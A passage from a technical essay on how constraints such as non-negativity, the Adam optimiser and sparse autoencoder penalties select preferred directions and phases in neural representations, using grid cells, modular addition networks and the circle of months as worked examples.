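The average is greatest when the phases sum to zero, which makes the peaks of the three waves coincide on a hexagonal lattice. When the phases sum to 180°, the pattern is inverted, with deep troughs where the peaks were, and the share of f₊ falls from 0.64 to 0.36.

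Replacing g by −g leaves the original objective unchanged, because every term in it is quadratic. The cubic term changes sign, so non-negativity removes the sign ambiguity as well as some of the rotation ambiguity. Other constraints could do the same. Sorscher and colleagues argue that any non-linearity with a cubic term favours hexagons, and that non-linearities which treat g and −g alike give squares.

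They also trained three kinds of network to produce place-cell activity, two of which had to track position from the animal's velocity. Broad place fields without negative surrounds gave square lattices in all three. Adding the surrounds gave irregular patterns made of many waves, and also requiring activity to be non-negative gave hexagons. They constrained the activity of the hidden neurons, whereas Dordek and colleagues constrained the weights in their single-layer network.

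### A hexagon does not fit inside one eigenspace of the torus

The triplet argument assumes that waves of the right length exist in every direction. That is true on an infinite plane, but a square room with opposite edges joined allows only waves that complete a whole number of cycles along each side. Their wavevectors therefore have whole-number coordinates, and three such wavevectors can never form an equilateral triangle. Any triangle whose corners have whole-number coordinates has an area that is a multiple of ½, but an equilateral triangle's area is √3/4 times its squared side, which would be irrational because the squared side is a whole number.

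The triangle can be nearly equilateral. For example, the wavevectors (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) add up to zero and have lengths 2, 2.24 and 2.24. The first belongs to a group of four waves that share one eigenvalue, and the other two belong to a group of eight that share another, so the resulting hexagonal pattern combines two eigenspaces.

Non-negativity does almost nothing to select a pattern inside the group of four. The group contains only horizontal and vertical waves of the same length, and shifting any mixture of them by half a wavelength in both directions turns it into its negative. Every mixture therefore has the same share, ½, so stripes and squares tie, as they do without the constraint.

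The hexagon can still win if the two eigenvalues are close. A third of its share of 0.64 belongs to the eigenvalue λ₁ of (2, 0), and two thirds to the eigenvalue λ₂ of the other waves. If we ignore the finer waves, it beats the stripes and squares when

0.64(λ₁ + 2λ₂)/3 > 0.5λ₁,

which is true if λ₂ is at least about two thirds of λ₁. The constraint therefore selects from a band of similar eigenvalues, not from one exact eigenspace. In a larger room the allowed waves are closer together, so the band contains many more of them and their eigenvalues differ less. The triangles can then be closer to equilateral.

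Non-negativity affects what one can predict from a list of eigenvalues. An unconstrained neuron ends up in the leading eigenspace even if the next eigenvalue is only slightly smaller. If the weights must be non-negative, its pattern may have components in both eigenspaces, in which case the projector onto the leading one would describe it poorly.

### What non-negativity leaves free

On an infinite plane, the phases of a hexagonal pattern's three waves must sum to zero, so two are free. Changing these two slides the pattern across the plane. The direction of the first wave is also free, and changing it rotates the pattern. As with the rules for choosing a basis, no constraint that treats all places and directions alike can fix the pattern's position or orientation.

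A finite room restricts the orientation somewhat. Dordek and colleagues measured the smallest angle between the lattice's axes and the walls. A hexagonal lattice repeats every 60° and the walls every 90°, so this angle is at most 15°. It varied from 0° to 15° as they changed the width of the place fields, and their analysis indicates that all angles become equally likely as the room grows. Measurements in rats instead peak near 7.5°, which is the average of the uniform distribution, so the model matches the average angle but not the spread.

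The same calculation applies to smaller rings of concepts, such as the twelve months. Suppose only the slowest pair of waves has a non-zero eigenvalue, and let f be the wave cos(θ − α). Months half a year apart have opposite values, so f₊ has a share of exactly ½ for every α, and non-negativity does not favour any phase.

On a ring of seven days, no two days are exactly opposite, and the share varies slightly with the phase α. It is 0.508 when the peak falls on a day and 0.492 when it falls halfway between two days. Non-negativity therefore reduces a continuous range of phases to seven, one centred on each day, but does not distinguish among them. The preference is weak, so a small irregularity in the data could outweigh it.

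### Real grid cells share an orientation

A rat has thousands of grid cells, which come in groups called *modules*. The cells in a module have the same spacing and orientation, but their patterns are shifted relative to one another. To model several cells, Dordek and colleagues trained 50 output neurons in order, subtracting from each neuron's input what earlier neurons had captured. The more regular hexagons had two main spacings, in a ratio of about 1.4. Experiments have found a similar ratio between the spacings of neighbouring modules, but they have also found at least five modules.

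Sorscher and colleagues doubt that this ratio explains the biology. The shortest wavevectors on a square torus have lengths in the ratios 1, √2, 2, √5 and 2√2, and several of the steps between them are factors of about 1.4, so the ratio may come from the choice of a square room with joined edges. Having more neurons also allows a wider range of wavelengths, so wavevectors of unequal length can form triangles and sum to zero. For example, a wave can combine with another at twice its frequency to give stripes. Sorscher and colleagues show that this combination contributes at most 1.5 to the cubic term, compared with 1.63 for equilateral triangles, so hexagons keep a small advantage.

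The theory's need for a negative surround has drawn more criticism. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete report that grid-like units appear in such networks only under biologically invalid settings and that these units lack key properties of real grid cells. In a follow-up, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer and others compared two of the theory's assumptions with recordings from place cells and found evidence against both.

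Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the dispute. They do not think the need for finely tuned settings rules out the model, because a brain could have those settings. They consider the shape of the place fields a more serious problem. Simple bumps fit real place cells better than differences of Gaussians do, and many realistic shapes do not produce grid cells in this model.

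Their other main objection is that, without further requirements, the model neurons fall into two groups whose lattices differ in orientation by 30°, a pattern that experiments have not found. The symmetry of a square room probably explains the two groups. Turning any solution by 90° gives an equally good one, and because a hexagonal lattice repeats every 60°, a turn of 90° looks the same as a turn of 30°. Non-negativity doesn't favour either orientation, so different neurons can have different ones.

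Dorrell and Whittington argue that the missing factor is *path integration*, keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. If all the cells in a module have shifted copies of one pattern, the active cell and the animal's step determine which cell should fire next, by the same rule everywhere in the room. If the cells had different orientations, the network would need different rules for different places. Networks trained for path integration as well as position do develop hexagonal cells with a common orientation.

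A shared orientation is a disadvantage if the only aim is to encode position. Two places that produce the same response in one cell of a module produce the same response in all its other cells, whereas cells with different orientations could distinguish them. Dorrell and Whittington therefore treat the shared orientation as evidence that grid cells serve path integration.

Sorscher and colleagues had already trained networks for path integration in 2019. In a longer study, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), they found that networks with non-negative activity had higher gridness scores than unrestricted networks at every strength of weight regularisation they tried. The non-negative networks still needed place cells with a surround. It is also unclear how these networks update their position. According to Dorrell and Whittington, other researchers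 have found that cells with striped patterns perform the update, and that such networks can track position without their grid cells.

Both sides of the dispute rely on non-negativity. Dorrell's own theory, in *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), derives hexagonal lattices from path integration and non-negative activity. According to the review, successful models of grid cells always include a constraint, on either the activity or the weights, that breaks the freedom to rotate the neurons' activity. The two sides disagree about which waves the constraint acts on and why the cells share an orientation.

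### Localised responses on a ring

Non-negativity can also produce neurons that each respond to one stretch of a ring. Sengupta and colleagues showed this in 2018 for *similarity matching*, an objective that Dorrell and Whittington describe in their review. Each input x produces a vector g(x) of neural responses, and the network maximises the average over all pairs of inputs of

(x·x′ − α) g(x)·g(x′).

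The objective rewards similar responses to two inputs only when the inputs' similarity exceeds a constant α. The response vector g(x) has a maximum length, and none of its entries can be negative. Sengupta and colleagues proved that with unlimited neurons, the best responses to inputs on a ring are localised bumps that together cover the ring.

We can see where the bumps come from by taking inputs on a circle of radius 1, where x·x′ = cos(θ − θ′). This similarity has only one eigenspace with a non-zero eigenvalue, the plane spanned by cos θ and sin θ. If responses could be negative and α were zero, two neurons with responses cos θ and sin θ would be optimal, and so would any rotation of the pair.

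With non-negative responses and α = 0, the earlier argument about positive parts shows that the best shape for each neuron is a cosine with its negative half replaced by zero, a bump that covers half the ring. A positive α penalises a neuron's average response, which raises the cut-off and narrows the bump, to about 113° at α = ½. Each bump covers only part of the ring, but evenly spaced copies give every input the same total squared response, so the population can meet the limit on length everywhere while each neuron keeps its best shape.

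These bumps lie partly outside the original eigenspace. In the half-ring bump, 50% of the squared length comes from the wave with one cycle, 41% from the constant, 9% from the wave with two cycles, and less than 1% from faster waves. A researcher who looked only for cos θ and sin θ would therefore miss half of this bump's squared length. Narrower bumps have a larger share from fast waves.

The constraint also changes the shape of the whole representation. Inputs on opposite sides of the ring have an inner product of −1, but two non-negative vectors cannot have a negative inner product. With half-ring bumps, opposite inputs activate entirely different neurons, so their responses have an inner product of 0. The Gram matrix of the responses therefore differs from that of the inputs. It still has the ring's symmetry, because the inner product of two responses depends only on the distance between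 their inputs.

Grid cells differ from these bumps mainly because the objective rewards different waves. In the ring example, the rewarded wave completes one cycle, so its positive part has one bump. If the similarity were cos 3(θ − θ′) instead, the best response would have three evenly spaced bumps. The difference-of-Gaussians input likewise favours waves much shorter than the room, and each model grid cell has many peaks. Dorrell and Whittington find that when neurons are plentiful, single-peaked place cells are the best code under all the objectives they compare. When neurons are scarce, the same kind of similarity objective, combined with a path-integration requirement, gives a module of grid cells.

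Unlike the plane of cos θ and sin θ, a bump has a definite phase, but the objective does not determine which neuron has which phase. Moving every bump by the same angle does not change the objective's value. With unlimited neurons, the shift leaves the population as a whole unchanged, because every phase has a neuron that responds most there. But if there are only twelve neurons on a ring of months, the bumps could be centred on the months or halfway between them, and only details of the inputs or training could determine which.

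## Which neuron directions trained networks use

In an artificial network, the loss, the optimiser, the activation function or the random starting weights could determine where a neuron's peak falls on a ring. To compare them, we need to separate two properties of a neuron. Suppose the vectors of the months lie on a circle, with month j at angle θ_j, and a neuron reads from direction w. Its weighted sum for month j is then

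w·x_j = c + ρ cos(θ_j − φ),

where the angle φ is the neuron's *phase*. The neuron responds most to the month nearest φ. The direction w also has an orientation relative to the coordinates of activation space. It could lie along the seventh coordinate, for example, or spread evenly over all of them. A neuron that reads only the seventh coordinate may peak at March in one network and at August in another, depending on how the circle lies in the space.

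### Rotating the residual stream

The layers of a transformer share one vector x, called the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. A layer of neurons changes x to x + W_out f(W_in x). The rows of W_in are the neurons' reading directions, the columns of W_out are their writing directions, and f is their non-linear activation function.

Take any orthogonal matrix R, and replace x by Rx, W_in by W_inRᵀ and W_out by RW_out. The layer now produces

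Rx + RW_out f(W_inRᵀRx) = R(x + W_out f(W_in x)),

which is the old result, rotated. Attention layers also read and write through matrices, so the same change works for them. If we rotate the word vectors at the start and undo the rotation at the end, the network makes exactly the same predictions. The loss is therefore equal for every R and favours no set of axes in the residual stream. The argument assumes that any normalisation between layers also ignores the coordinates.

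The rotation doesn't change phases. Each neuron's weighted sum stays the same, because W_in RᵀRx = W_in x, so a neuron that peaked at March still does. Evidence that networks use certain axes in the residual stream more than others therefore doesn't show that they use certain phases more than others.

If the data's statistics stay the same when every month is replaced by the next, we can give each month's vector and output weights to the next month without changing the loss. This shifts every neuron's phase by one month relative to the month names. The loss can therefore determine the differences between neurons' phases, but not which month a particular neuron responds to most strongly.

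### Adam and the coordinate axes

Without preferred axes, a large feature should spread over all d coordinates of the residual stream, with about 1/√d of its size on each. But Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had absolute values above 6.

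Elhage and colleagues mainly measured the *kurtosis* of each activation vector's coordinates, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by their squared variance. Features in random directions give approximately normally distributed coordinates, with a kurtosis of 3, whereas a vector with a single non-zero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The model's values were far above 3, and they fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations at random before measuring.

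They then tested possible causes:

- Standard layer normalisation depends slightly on the coordinates. With a version that does not, the model trained equally well and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might make some axes better than others. But rotating the trained model's weights changed its loss by much less than a new random seed does.
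- In a third experiment, they inserted a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers, and trained the model with it in place. Large values then appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. When every read and write had its own rotation, the large values nearly disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original.

So the network does not need preferred axes, but something in training produces them. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by the same amount η, whatever the size of its gradient.

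For example, if two weights have gradient (1, 0.2), Adam's first step is η(−1, −1). With the axes turned by 45°, the gradient is (0.849, −0.566) and the step is η(−1, 1), which is η(−1.41, 0) in the original axes. The two steps differ in direction by 45°. Ordinary gradient descent moves along (−1, −0.2) in both cases.

Changing the optimiser tests the explanation directly. A 12-million-parameter language model trained with Adam on simple children's stories reaches a kurtosis more than 100 above the 3 of a normal distribution. The same model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum stays at about 3 throughout training, although it needs roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the effect, at least in small models, but it doesn't explain why dividing by gradient sizes pulls features towards the axes.

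Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested whether Adam depends on the choice of coordinates inside attention heads. A head compares two words through the product W_QᵀW_K of two weight matrices, and multiplying both matrices by the same orthogonal matrix leaves the product unchanged. Singh used this to make pairs of transformers that computed the same function from different weights, then trained each pair on addition modulo 47, with the same data in the same order.

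After one step with Adam, the two outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as when Singh only perturbed the starting weights by 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. With SGD, or with a version of Adam that divides every gradient by one shared number, the pairs stayed as close as the perturbed copies. Under Adam, an arbitrary choice of coordinates therefore changes what the attention heads learn to compute, not only how the weights store it. The experiment did not rotate the residual stream or measure whether features line up with its axes.

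Some optimisers that adapt their step sizes do not have this dependence. *Shampoo*, for example, multiplies each layer's whole gradient matrix by other matrices instead of rescaling its entries one by one. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that, with an update of this kind, rotating the input data only rotates the first layer's weights.

None of these results determines the phase of a circle. Even if Adam aligned the circle of months with the plane of two coordinates, a kurtosis test could not detect its phase, because the test depends on cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ, whose average over twelve evenly spaced months is ¾ wherever January lies on the circle.

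If the data are symmetric and the starting weights for all months come from the same random distribution, a neuron trained with Adam is also equally likely to peak at any month. Adam applies the same rule to every weight, so, as Singh notes, reordering the weights before training only reorders the result. Moving each month's vector and output weights to the next month is one such reordering. Adam could still produce more peaks on the months than halfway between them, because no reordering of the weights moves a peak by half a month.

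### Non-negative activity and independent factors

The ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, gives neurons preferred axes in the space of their outputs. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved which axes a non-negativity constraint favours. Let e₁, …, e_k be independent factors with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The neurons' outputs are z = Me + b, where M is a matrix of weights and b is a list of baselines. All outputs must be non-negative, and their total variance is fixed at C. Among such codes, those with the smallest average squared activity have neurons that each depend on at most one factor.

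The proof compares baselines. Independent factors can all take their worst values at once, so neuron j needs a baseline of at least a times the sum of |M_jk| over all factors k. The average squared activity is C plus the sum of the squared baselines, which gives

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² × sum over neurons j and factors k ≠ l of |M_jk||M_jl|.

Only the second term depends on mixing, and it is zero when no neuron combines two factors. For example, a neuron that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ needs a baseline of 1.4a, which adds 1.96a² to the penalty. Two separate neurons with the same weights add only 0.64a² + 0.36a² = a².

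Low activity alone would not have this effect, because rotating the outputs preserves their total squared size. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) makes this point about squared penalties in general and says that non-negativity breaks the symmetry.

For a circle of months, the theorem gives a cosine neuron and a sine neuron no advantage over any other arrangement. The cosine and sine of an evenly distributed angle are uncorrelated but not independent. When the cosine is −1, the sine must be 0, so the two can never reach their extreme values together. A neuron that mixes them computes m cos θ + n sin θ, which is a single wave of amplitude √(m² + n²). It needs a baseline equal to that amplitude, which adds m² + n² to the penalty, the same as two separate neurons would. The total penalty is therefore 3C for every choice of phases.

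Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) replaced independence with an exact condition in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. The neurons separate two factors if and only if an ellipse calculated from the factors' ranges and correlation fits inside the smallest convex region that contains all the data. For a full circle, the ellipse coincides with the boundary of the region, which is the tie we just found.

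With only twelve months, the region is a twelve-sided polygon, and the ellipse sticks out between its corners, so separation along the January and April axes is not optimal. A neuron whose lowest point falls halfway between two months needs a baseline of only cos 15° = 0.966 times its amplitude, which lowers the total from 3C to 2.87C. The best phases are therefore the twelve midpoints between months, which are all equally good, though their advantage over other phases is small.

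The condition is more informative about neurons that handle several waves or several circles. Dorrell and colleagues extended their argument to factors with more than one dimension, such as angles. If every month occurs with every hour of the day, separate neurons should represent the two circles, although the result does not determine any neuron's phase within its circle. But waves on the same circle should mix in the same neuron if the frequency of one is a whole-number multiple of the other's. Adding 0.25 cos 2θ to cos θ raises the lowest value from −1 to −0.75, so one neuron with the sum has a squared baseline of 0.56, compared with a total of 1.06 for two separate neurons. This reduction depends on the phase of the faster wave relative to the slower one, but the pair can still be shifted together to any position on the circle.

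These theorems assume that the neurons' outputs are linear in the factors, which ReLU outputs generally are not. In a correction to their paper, Whittington and colleagues describe a code that represents two independent factors with four ReLU neurons. Each neuron responds to a mixture of both factors, but the code needs only half the activity of the best linear code. In their example the neurons' axes are 45° from the factors' axes, but any other angle gives the same activity. So requiring activity to be non-negative and low does not always favour the factors' axes, even when the factors are independent.

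The evidence for ReLU networks is therefore experimental. Whittington and colleagues found neurons aligned with single factors in deep ReLU networks trained with penalties on activity and weights. Dorrell and colleagues trained ReLU networks to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region the pixel was. Separate neurons represented the two answers when all combinations of the answers occurred. Removing the extreme combinations made neurons mix the two answers, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. In these tasks each factor has its own range of values, unlike the cosine and sine of one angle.

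### How phases spread in modular addition

The clearest measurements of phase come from networks that learn *modular addition*. Given whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, these networks output the remainder of a + b after division by p. The numbers form a ring, like the hours on a clock, and the task treats them symmetrically. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that small transformers solve this task by placing the numbers on circles and adding them as rotations.

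He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 ReLU neurons and p = 23. Each neuron has one input weight for each number, which it uses for both a and b, and one output weight for each possible answer. After training, a neuron's weights for number j were

input: α cos(ωj − φ), output: β cos(ωj − ψ), with ψ = 2φ.

Here ω = 2πk/23, and the frequency k is a whole number from 1 to 11. Gromov and others had already reported such waves and the relation between their phases. In the spectral account, each neuron reads from a single two-dimensional eigenspace of the ring, and φ is the neuron's direction within that plane.

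The task explains why the output phase is twice the input phase. The neuron adds its input weights for a and b, and

cos(ωa − φ) + cos(ωb − φ) = 2 cos(ω(a − b)/2) cos(ω(a + b)/2 − φ).

He and colleagues replace ReLU with squaring to make the analysis easier. The neuron's contribution to answer c is then proportional to cos²(ω(a − b)/2) times

cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(ωc − 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) − 4φ).

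The first term is largest at the correct answer and does not contain φ. If ψ were not 2φ, this peak would be in the wrong place. The other two terms are errors that depend on φ, and they cancel only if several neurons with the same frequency have phases for which exp(2iφ) and exp(4iφ) both average to zero.

| Phases of the neurons | Size of average exp(2iφ) | Size of average exp(4iφ) |
|---|---|---|
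| One neuron | 1 | 1 |
| 0° and 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 0°, 60° and 120° | 0 | 0 |
| 14 random phases | typically 0.27 | typically 0.27 |

A cosine neuron and a sine neuron are enough to locate a number on the circle, but they remove only one of the two errors. Three neurons 60° apart remove both, and rotating all three by the same angle doesn't change this. Evenly spaced phases therefore suit the task, and any starting angle works equally well.

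In the trained network, the phases at each frequency were close to uniform around the circle, and the neurons had similar amplitudes. The averages of cos kφ and sin kφ were near zero for k = 1 to 4. He and colleagues also replaced ReLU after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with no activation function. The spread of phases cancels the part of ReLU that changes sign with its input, so the network relies on the part that does not.

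Smaller groups of neurons are less regular. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) plots the phases of neurons that share a frequency, including a group of 14. The phases formed an even grid only about half the time and otherwise looked random, and the paper does not explain why. Training therefore does not always find the even spacing that would best cancel the errors.

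The geometry of the layer also depends on how a neuron's phases for its two inputs are related. If the phases for a and b are equal, the formula for the sum shows that all the neurons' weighted sums at one frequency lie in a plane and fill a disc. If the two phases vary independently of each other across neurons, the sums lie on a torus in four dimensions. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives the shape from the distribution of the phases, which it treats as random outcomes of the starting weights and training, and checks its assumptions across thousands of trained networks.

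### Where a neuron's frequency and phase come from

Before training, a neuron's random weights contain waves of every frequency. He et al. followed these waves in networks with small starting weights, where the neurons hardly affect one another at first. Each wave's amplitude grows at a rate proportional to cos D, where D = 2φ − ψ is the difference between its phases, and D moves towards zero at a rate proportional to sin D. The starting weights therefore determine which frequency eventually dominates the neuron, because a wave that starts large and with D near zero grows faster than the others.

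*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the final phases are uniform around the circle and independent of frequency. Adding any angle δ to φ and 2δ to ψ leaves D unchanged, so training moves the shifted neuron in the same way as the original. The random start makes every δ equally likely, and training preserves this. The proof assumes a squared activation, an odd number of elements on the ring, very small training steps and starting weights drawn uniformly from a sphere. It does not cover ReLU or the variant of Adam used to train the 512-neuron network, but that network's phases were also nearly uniform.

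Under the same assumptions, a neuron is equally likely to end up with any frequency. A network with 512 neurons will almost certainly use all 11 frequencies in every run. A network with 20 neurons would miss about 1.6 of them on average, and different runs would miss different ones. The set of frequencies in a small network may therefore reveal little about the task.

When a group has irreducible pieces of different dimensions, the starting weights can matter more than the objective. He and colleagues found that neurons settled more often in high-dimensional pieces, even though the quantity that training increases can reach higher values in low-dimensional ones. A random start puts more weight in the high-dimensional pieces, which gives them an advantage during training.

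*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained without *weight decay*, a steady shrinking of the weights, need not settle on one frequency. When He and colleagues trained a network on three quarters of the possible pairs, it first memorised those pairs using neurons that still contained several frequencies. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose.

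The months in a language model could behave differently, because they are not interchangeable in text. If differences between the months determined the phases, neurons in separately trained models should tend to peak at the same months. If the starting weights determined the phases, the peaks should differ from one model to the next, as they do in modular addition. A researcher could test this by measuring each neuron's phase relative to the months in several models trained on the same text from different random seeds. The models' activation spaces would not need to be aligned, because rotating a space together with its weights leaves every phase unchanged.

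## Which directions sparse autoencoders learn on a circle

Neuron directions come from training the network itself, but the directions of SAE latents come from a separate training run with an objective that researchers choose. Let z_j be the coefficient of latent j and d_j its *decoder direction*, a vector of length 1, so that the SAE rebuilds an activation x as the sum of the vectors z_jd_j. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use a standard form of the loss, which is the average over activations of

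‖x − sum over j of z_jd_j‖² + λ × sum over j of z_j.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which makes the SAE use few latents and small coefficients. λ sets the penalty's strength. If λ is small, the SAE reconstructs each activation almost exactly, and the best dictionary is the one with the smallest average sum of coefficients. We can calculate that sum for a circle.

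### The cost of rebuilding a circle

Let the activations lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, and let K decoder directions, with K at least 3, be equally spaced in its plane. Take two neighbouring directions, at angles 0 and 2π/K, and a point at angle t between them. The two directions rebuild the point exactly with the coefficients

sin(2π/K − t) / sin(2π/K) and sin t / sin(2π/K).

Both are non-negative, and their sum, which we can call the cost of the point, is

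cos(t − π/K) / cos(π/K).

No other nonnegative coefficients that rebuild x have a smaller sum. Let u be the vector of length 1/cos(π/K) that points midway between the two directions. Its inner product is 1 with each of them and less than 1 with any other direction. If nonnegative coefficients z_j rebuild x, then u·x equals the sum of z_j(u·d_j), which is at most the sum of the z_j. The sum of any such coefficients is therefore at least u·x, and the two coefficients above sum to exactly u·x.

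The cost is 1 when the point lies on a direction and 1/cos(π/K) when it lies halfway between two. Averaging over t from 0 to 2π/K gives

(K/2π) × 2 tan(π/K) = tan(π/K) / (π/K).

| Number of latents K | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1.654 | 1.273 | 1.103 | 1.055 | 1.023 | 1.006 |

The formula does not depend on the dictionary's phase. Turning all K directions by the same angle changes which stretch of the circle each pair reconstructs but leaves the average loss the same, so every phase is equally good.

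Adding latents always lowers the loss, but by less and less. Michaud and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. The loss fell slightly as each latent covered a shorter arc.

### Twelve months instead of a circle

The next case has twelve points instead of a circle, one for each month, spaced 30° apart, and still has four latents at right angles. A point at angle t past one of the latent directions has a sparsity penalty of cos t + sin t. If the directions point at months, the three months in each quarter of the circle are at t = 0°, 30° and 60°. If the directions fall halfway between months, the months are at t = 15°, 45° and 75°.

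| Directions | Costs of the three months | Average |
|---|---|---|
| On months | 1, 1.366, 1.366 | 1.244 |
| Halfway between months | 1.225, 1.414, 1.225 | 1.288 |

If we turn the directions by δ from one month towards the next, the average is 1.288 cos(15° − δ), which is lowest at δ = 0° and δ = 30°. The best dictionaries therefore put their latents on months. There are three: one on January, April, July and October, one on February, May, August and November, and one on the remaining four months. They are equally good because shifting the calendar by a month turns each into another.

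With twelve latents, the only dictionary that minimizes the average sum of coefficients has one latent pointing along each month. The coefficients of a vector of length 1 must add up to at least 1, and they add up to exactly 1 only if every latent in use points along that vector. An average of 1 therefore requires a latent along every month, which takes all twelve. Placing the latents halfway between months would raise the average to 1.035.

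Principal components have no preferred directions in this plane, because the months vary equally in every direction. An SAE's L1 penalty depends on the absolute values of the cosines, and their average changes as the dictionary rotates. The SAE can therefore learn specific directions in an eigenspace even though the spectral account doesn't determine any.

The directions an SAE learns depend on its type. Many recent SAEs have no L1 penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients for each activation, a design called *TopK*. With k = 1 and four latents, the average squared error is 0.167 if the latents are on months and 0.211 if they are halfway between. With k = 2, two neighbouring latents can reconstruct every month exactly at any phase, so the objective doesn't determine the phase. A real TopK SAE spreads its k active latents over everything in the activation, so a second latent may or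 may not be available for the months.

### What the Gram matrix determines

An SAE computes each coefficient by taking the inner product of x with an *encoder direction* e_j, adding a constant and replacing negative results with zero. If we replace x, e_j and d_j with Rx, Re_j and Rd_j, for any orthogonal matrix R, every coefficient stays the same, and so does the length of the reconstruction error. The loss is therefore unchanged, with either an L1 penalty or TopK, so rotating the data rotates the best dictionary in the same way.

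We can also write each decoder direction as a mixture of activations, d_j = c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + …, and do the same for the encoder directions. We can then compute every length and inner product in the loss from the Gram matrix. So the Gram matrix determines the best possible tables of coefficients, which list how strongly each latent fires on each concept. A symmetry of the data turns one best table into another. For the months, there are three best tables when there are four latents and one when there are twelve, if we ignore how the latents are numbered.

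The Gram matrix does not determine which plane in activation space contains the circle, so it does not determine the direction of a latent. A latent for March can point in different directions in two networks even if it fires identically in both. Comparing latents across networks therefore requires comparing the inputs they fire on, or first aligning the two activation spaces.

Two SAEs trained on the same network receive the same circle in the same plane, but they can still learn different dictionaries, either because several are equally good or because training stops at one that is not the best. Training may also depend on the coordinates even when the objective does not. Researchers commonly train SAEs with Adam, whose steps change when the axes rotate.

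### Real months

The months in a language model differ from the ideal ring in several ways, and most of these affect which dictionary is best.

The SAE averages its loss over text, so months mentioned more often count for more. With four latents on months, the average loss is 1.366 − 0.366s, where s is those four months' share of all month mentions. If one set of four has 40% of the mentions and another has 30%, their losses are 1.220 and 1.256. Unequal frequencies therefore break the tie among the three dictionaries, and could also favour uneven spacing. The Gram matrix of the twelve month vectors does not contain these frequencies.

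A month's activation varies with context. If its angle has a standard deviation of 10°, the advantage of placing four latents on months shrinks from 0.044 to about 0.004. With much more variation, the months blur into a continuous circle and the advantage disappears.

Higher harmonics, the waves with two or more cycles per year, keep the months' vectors from lying in a single plane. If association fades by a factor of e over six months, the formula from Karkada and colleagues puts about 60% of the months' variance in the plane of the slowest pair of waves. Four latents in that plane leave the other 40% unexplained. Twelve latents can reconstruct all of the variance, because each can point along the full vector of one month. Higher harmonics therefore favour one latent per month.

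Month vectors usually also share a component that separates months from other words. Suppose this component has length 1, equal to the radius of the circle. Using one latent for the shared component and four for the plane gives an average L1 penalty of 1 + 1.244 = 2.244, while using one latent per month gives √2 ≈ 1.414.

An SAE has a limited number of latents to represent the months and everything else in the text. In Michaud and colleagues' model of how an SAE allocates them, giving a latent to a new all-or-nothing feature lowers the loss by 1 − λ each time the feature occurs, or 0.9 at λ = 0.1, the value they used in some experiments. At the same λ, going from four month latents to twelve lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.244 per mention of a month, or 0.003 for each of the eight extra latents. The extra month latents are therefore worthwhile only once the remaining features are about 300 times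 rarer than the months.

Variation in activation length also matters because of how an SAE computes its coefficients. Four latents at right angles need no threshold because each coefficient is d_j·x, or zero if that is negative. For twelve latents, the coefficient can be 7.46(d_j·x) − 6.46, or zero if that is negative. This gives 1 on the latent's own month and 0 on its neighbours, but only if all activations have length 1. At length ½ the latent never fires, and at length 2 it also fires on neighbouring months.

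This probably explains the result that Michaud and colleagues consider the strongest argument against SAEs filling up with such latents. When they let the lengths vary from 0.5 to 2, the loss stopped falling once the SAE had about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, or four for a circle.

### Latents found in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for circles using SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components. Days and months formed circles in the right order in both models. Among 1,000 GPT-2 groups ranked by two scores that test whether a shape splits into simpler parts, the days group came 9th and the months group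 28th.

They argue that an SAE should learn many latents in such a plane, because rebuilding a circle from only two directions would keep both active at once. The calculation above supports this for a large dictionary, but it also shows how their search could fail. The search would link twelve evenly spaced latents into one group, because neighbours have a cosine of 0.87. It would not group four latents at right angles, whose cosines are 0 or −1.

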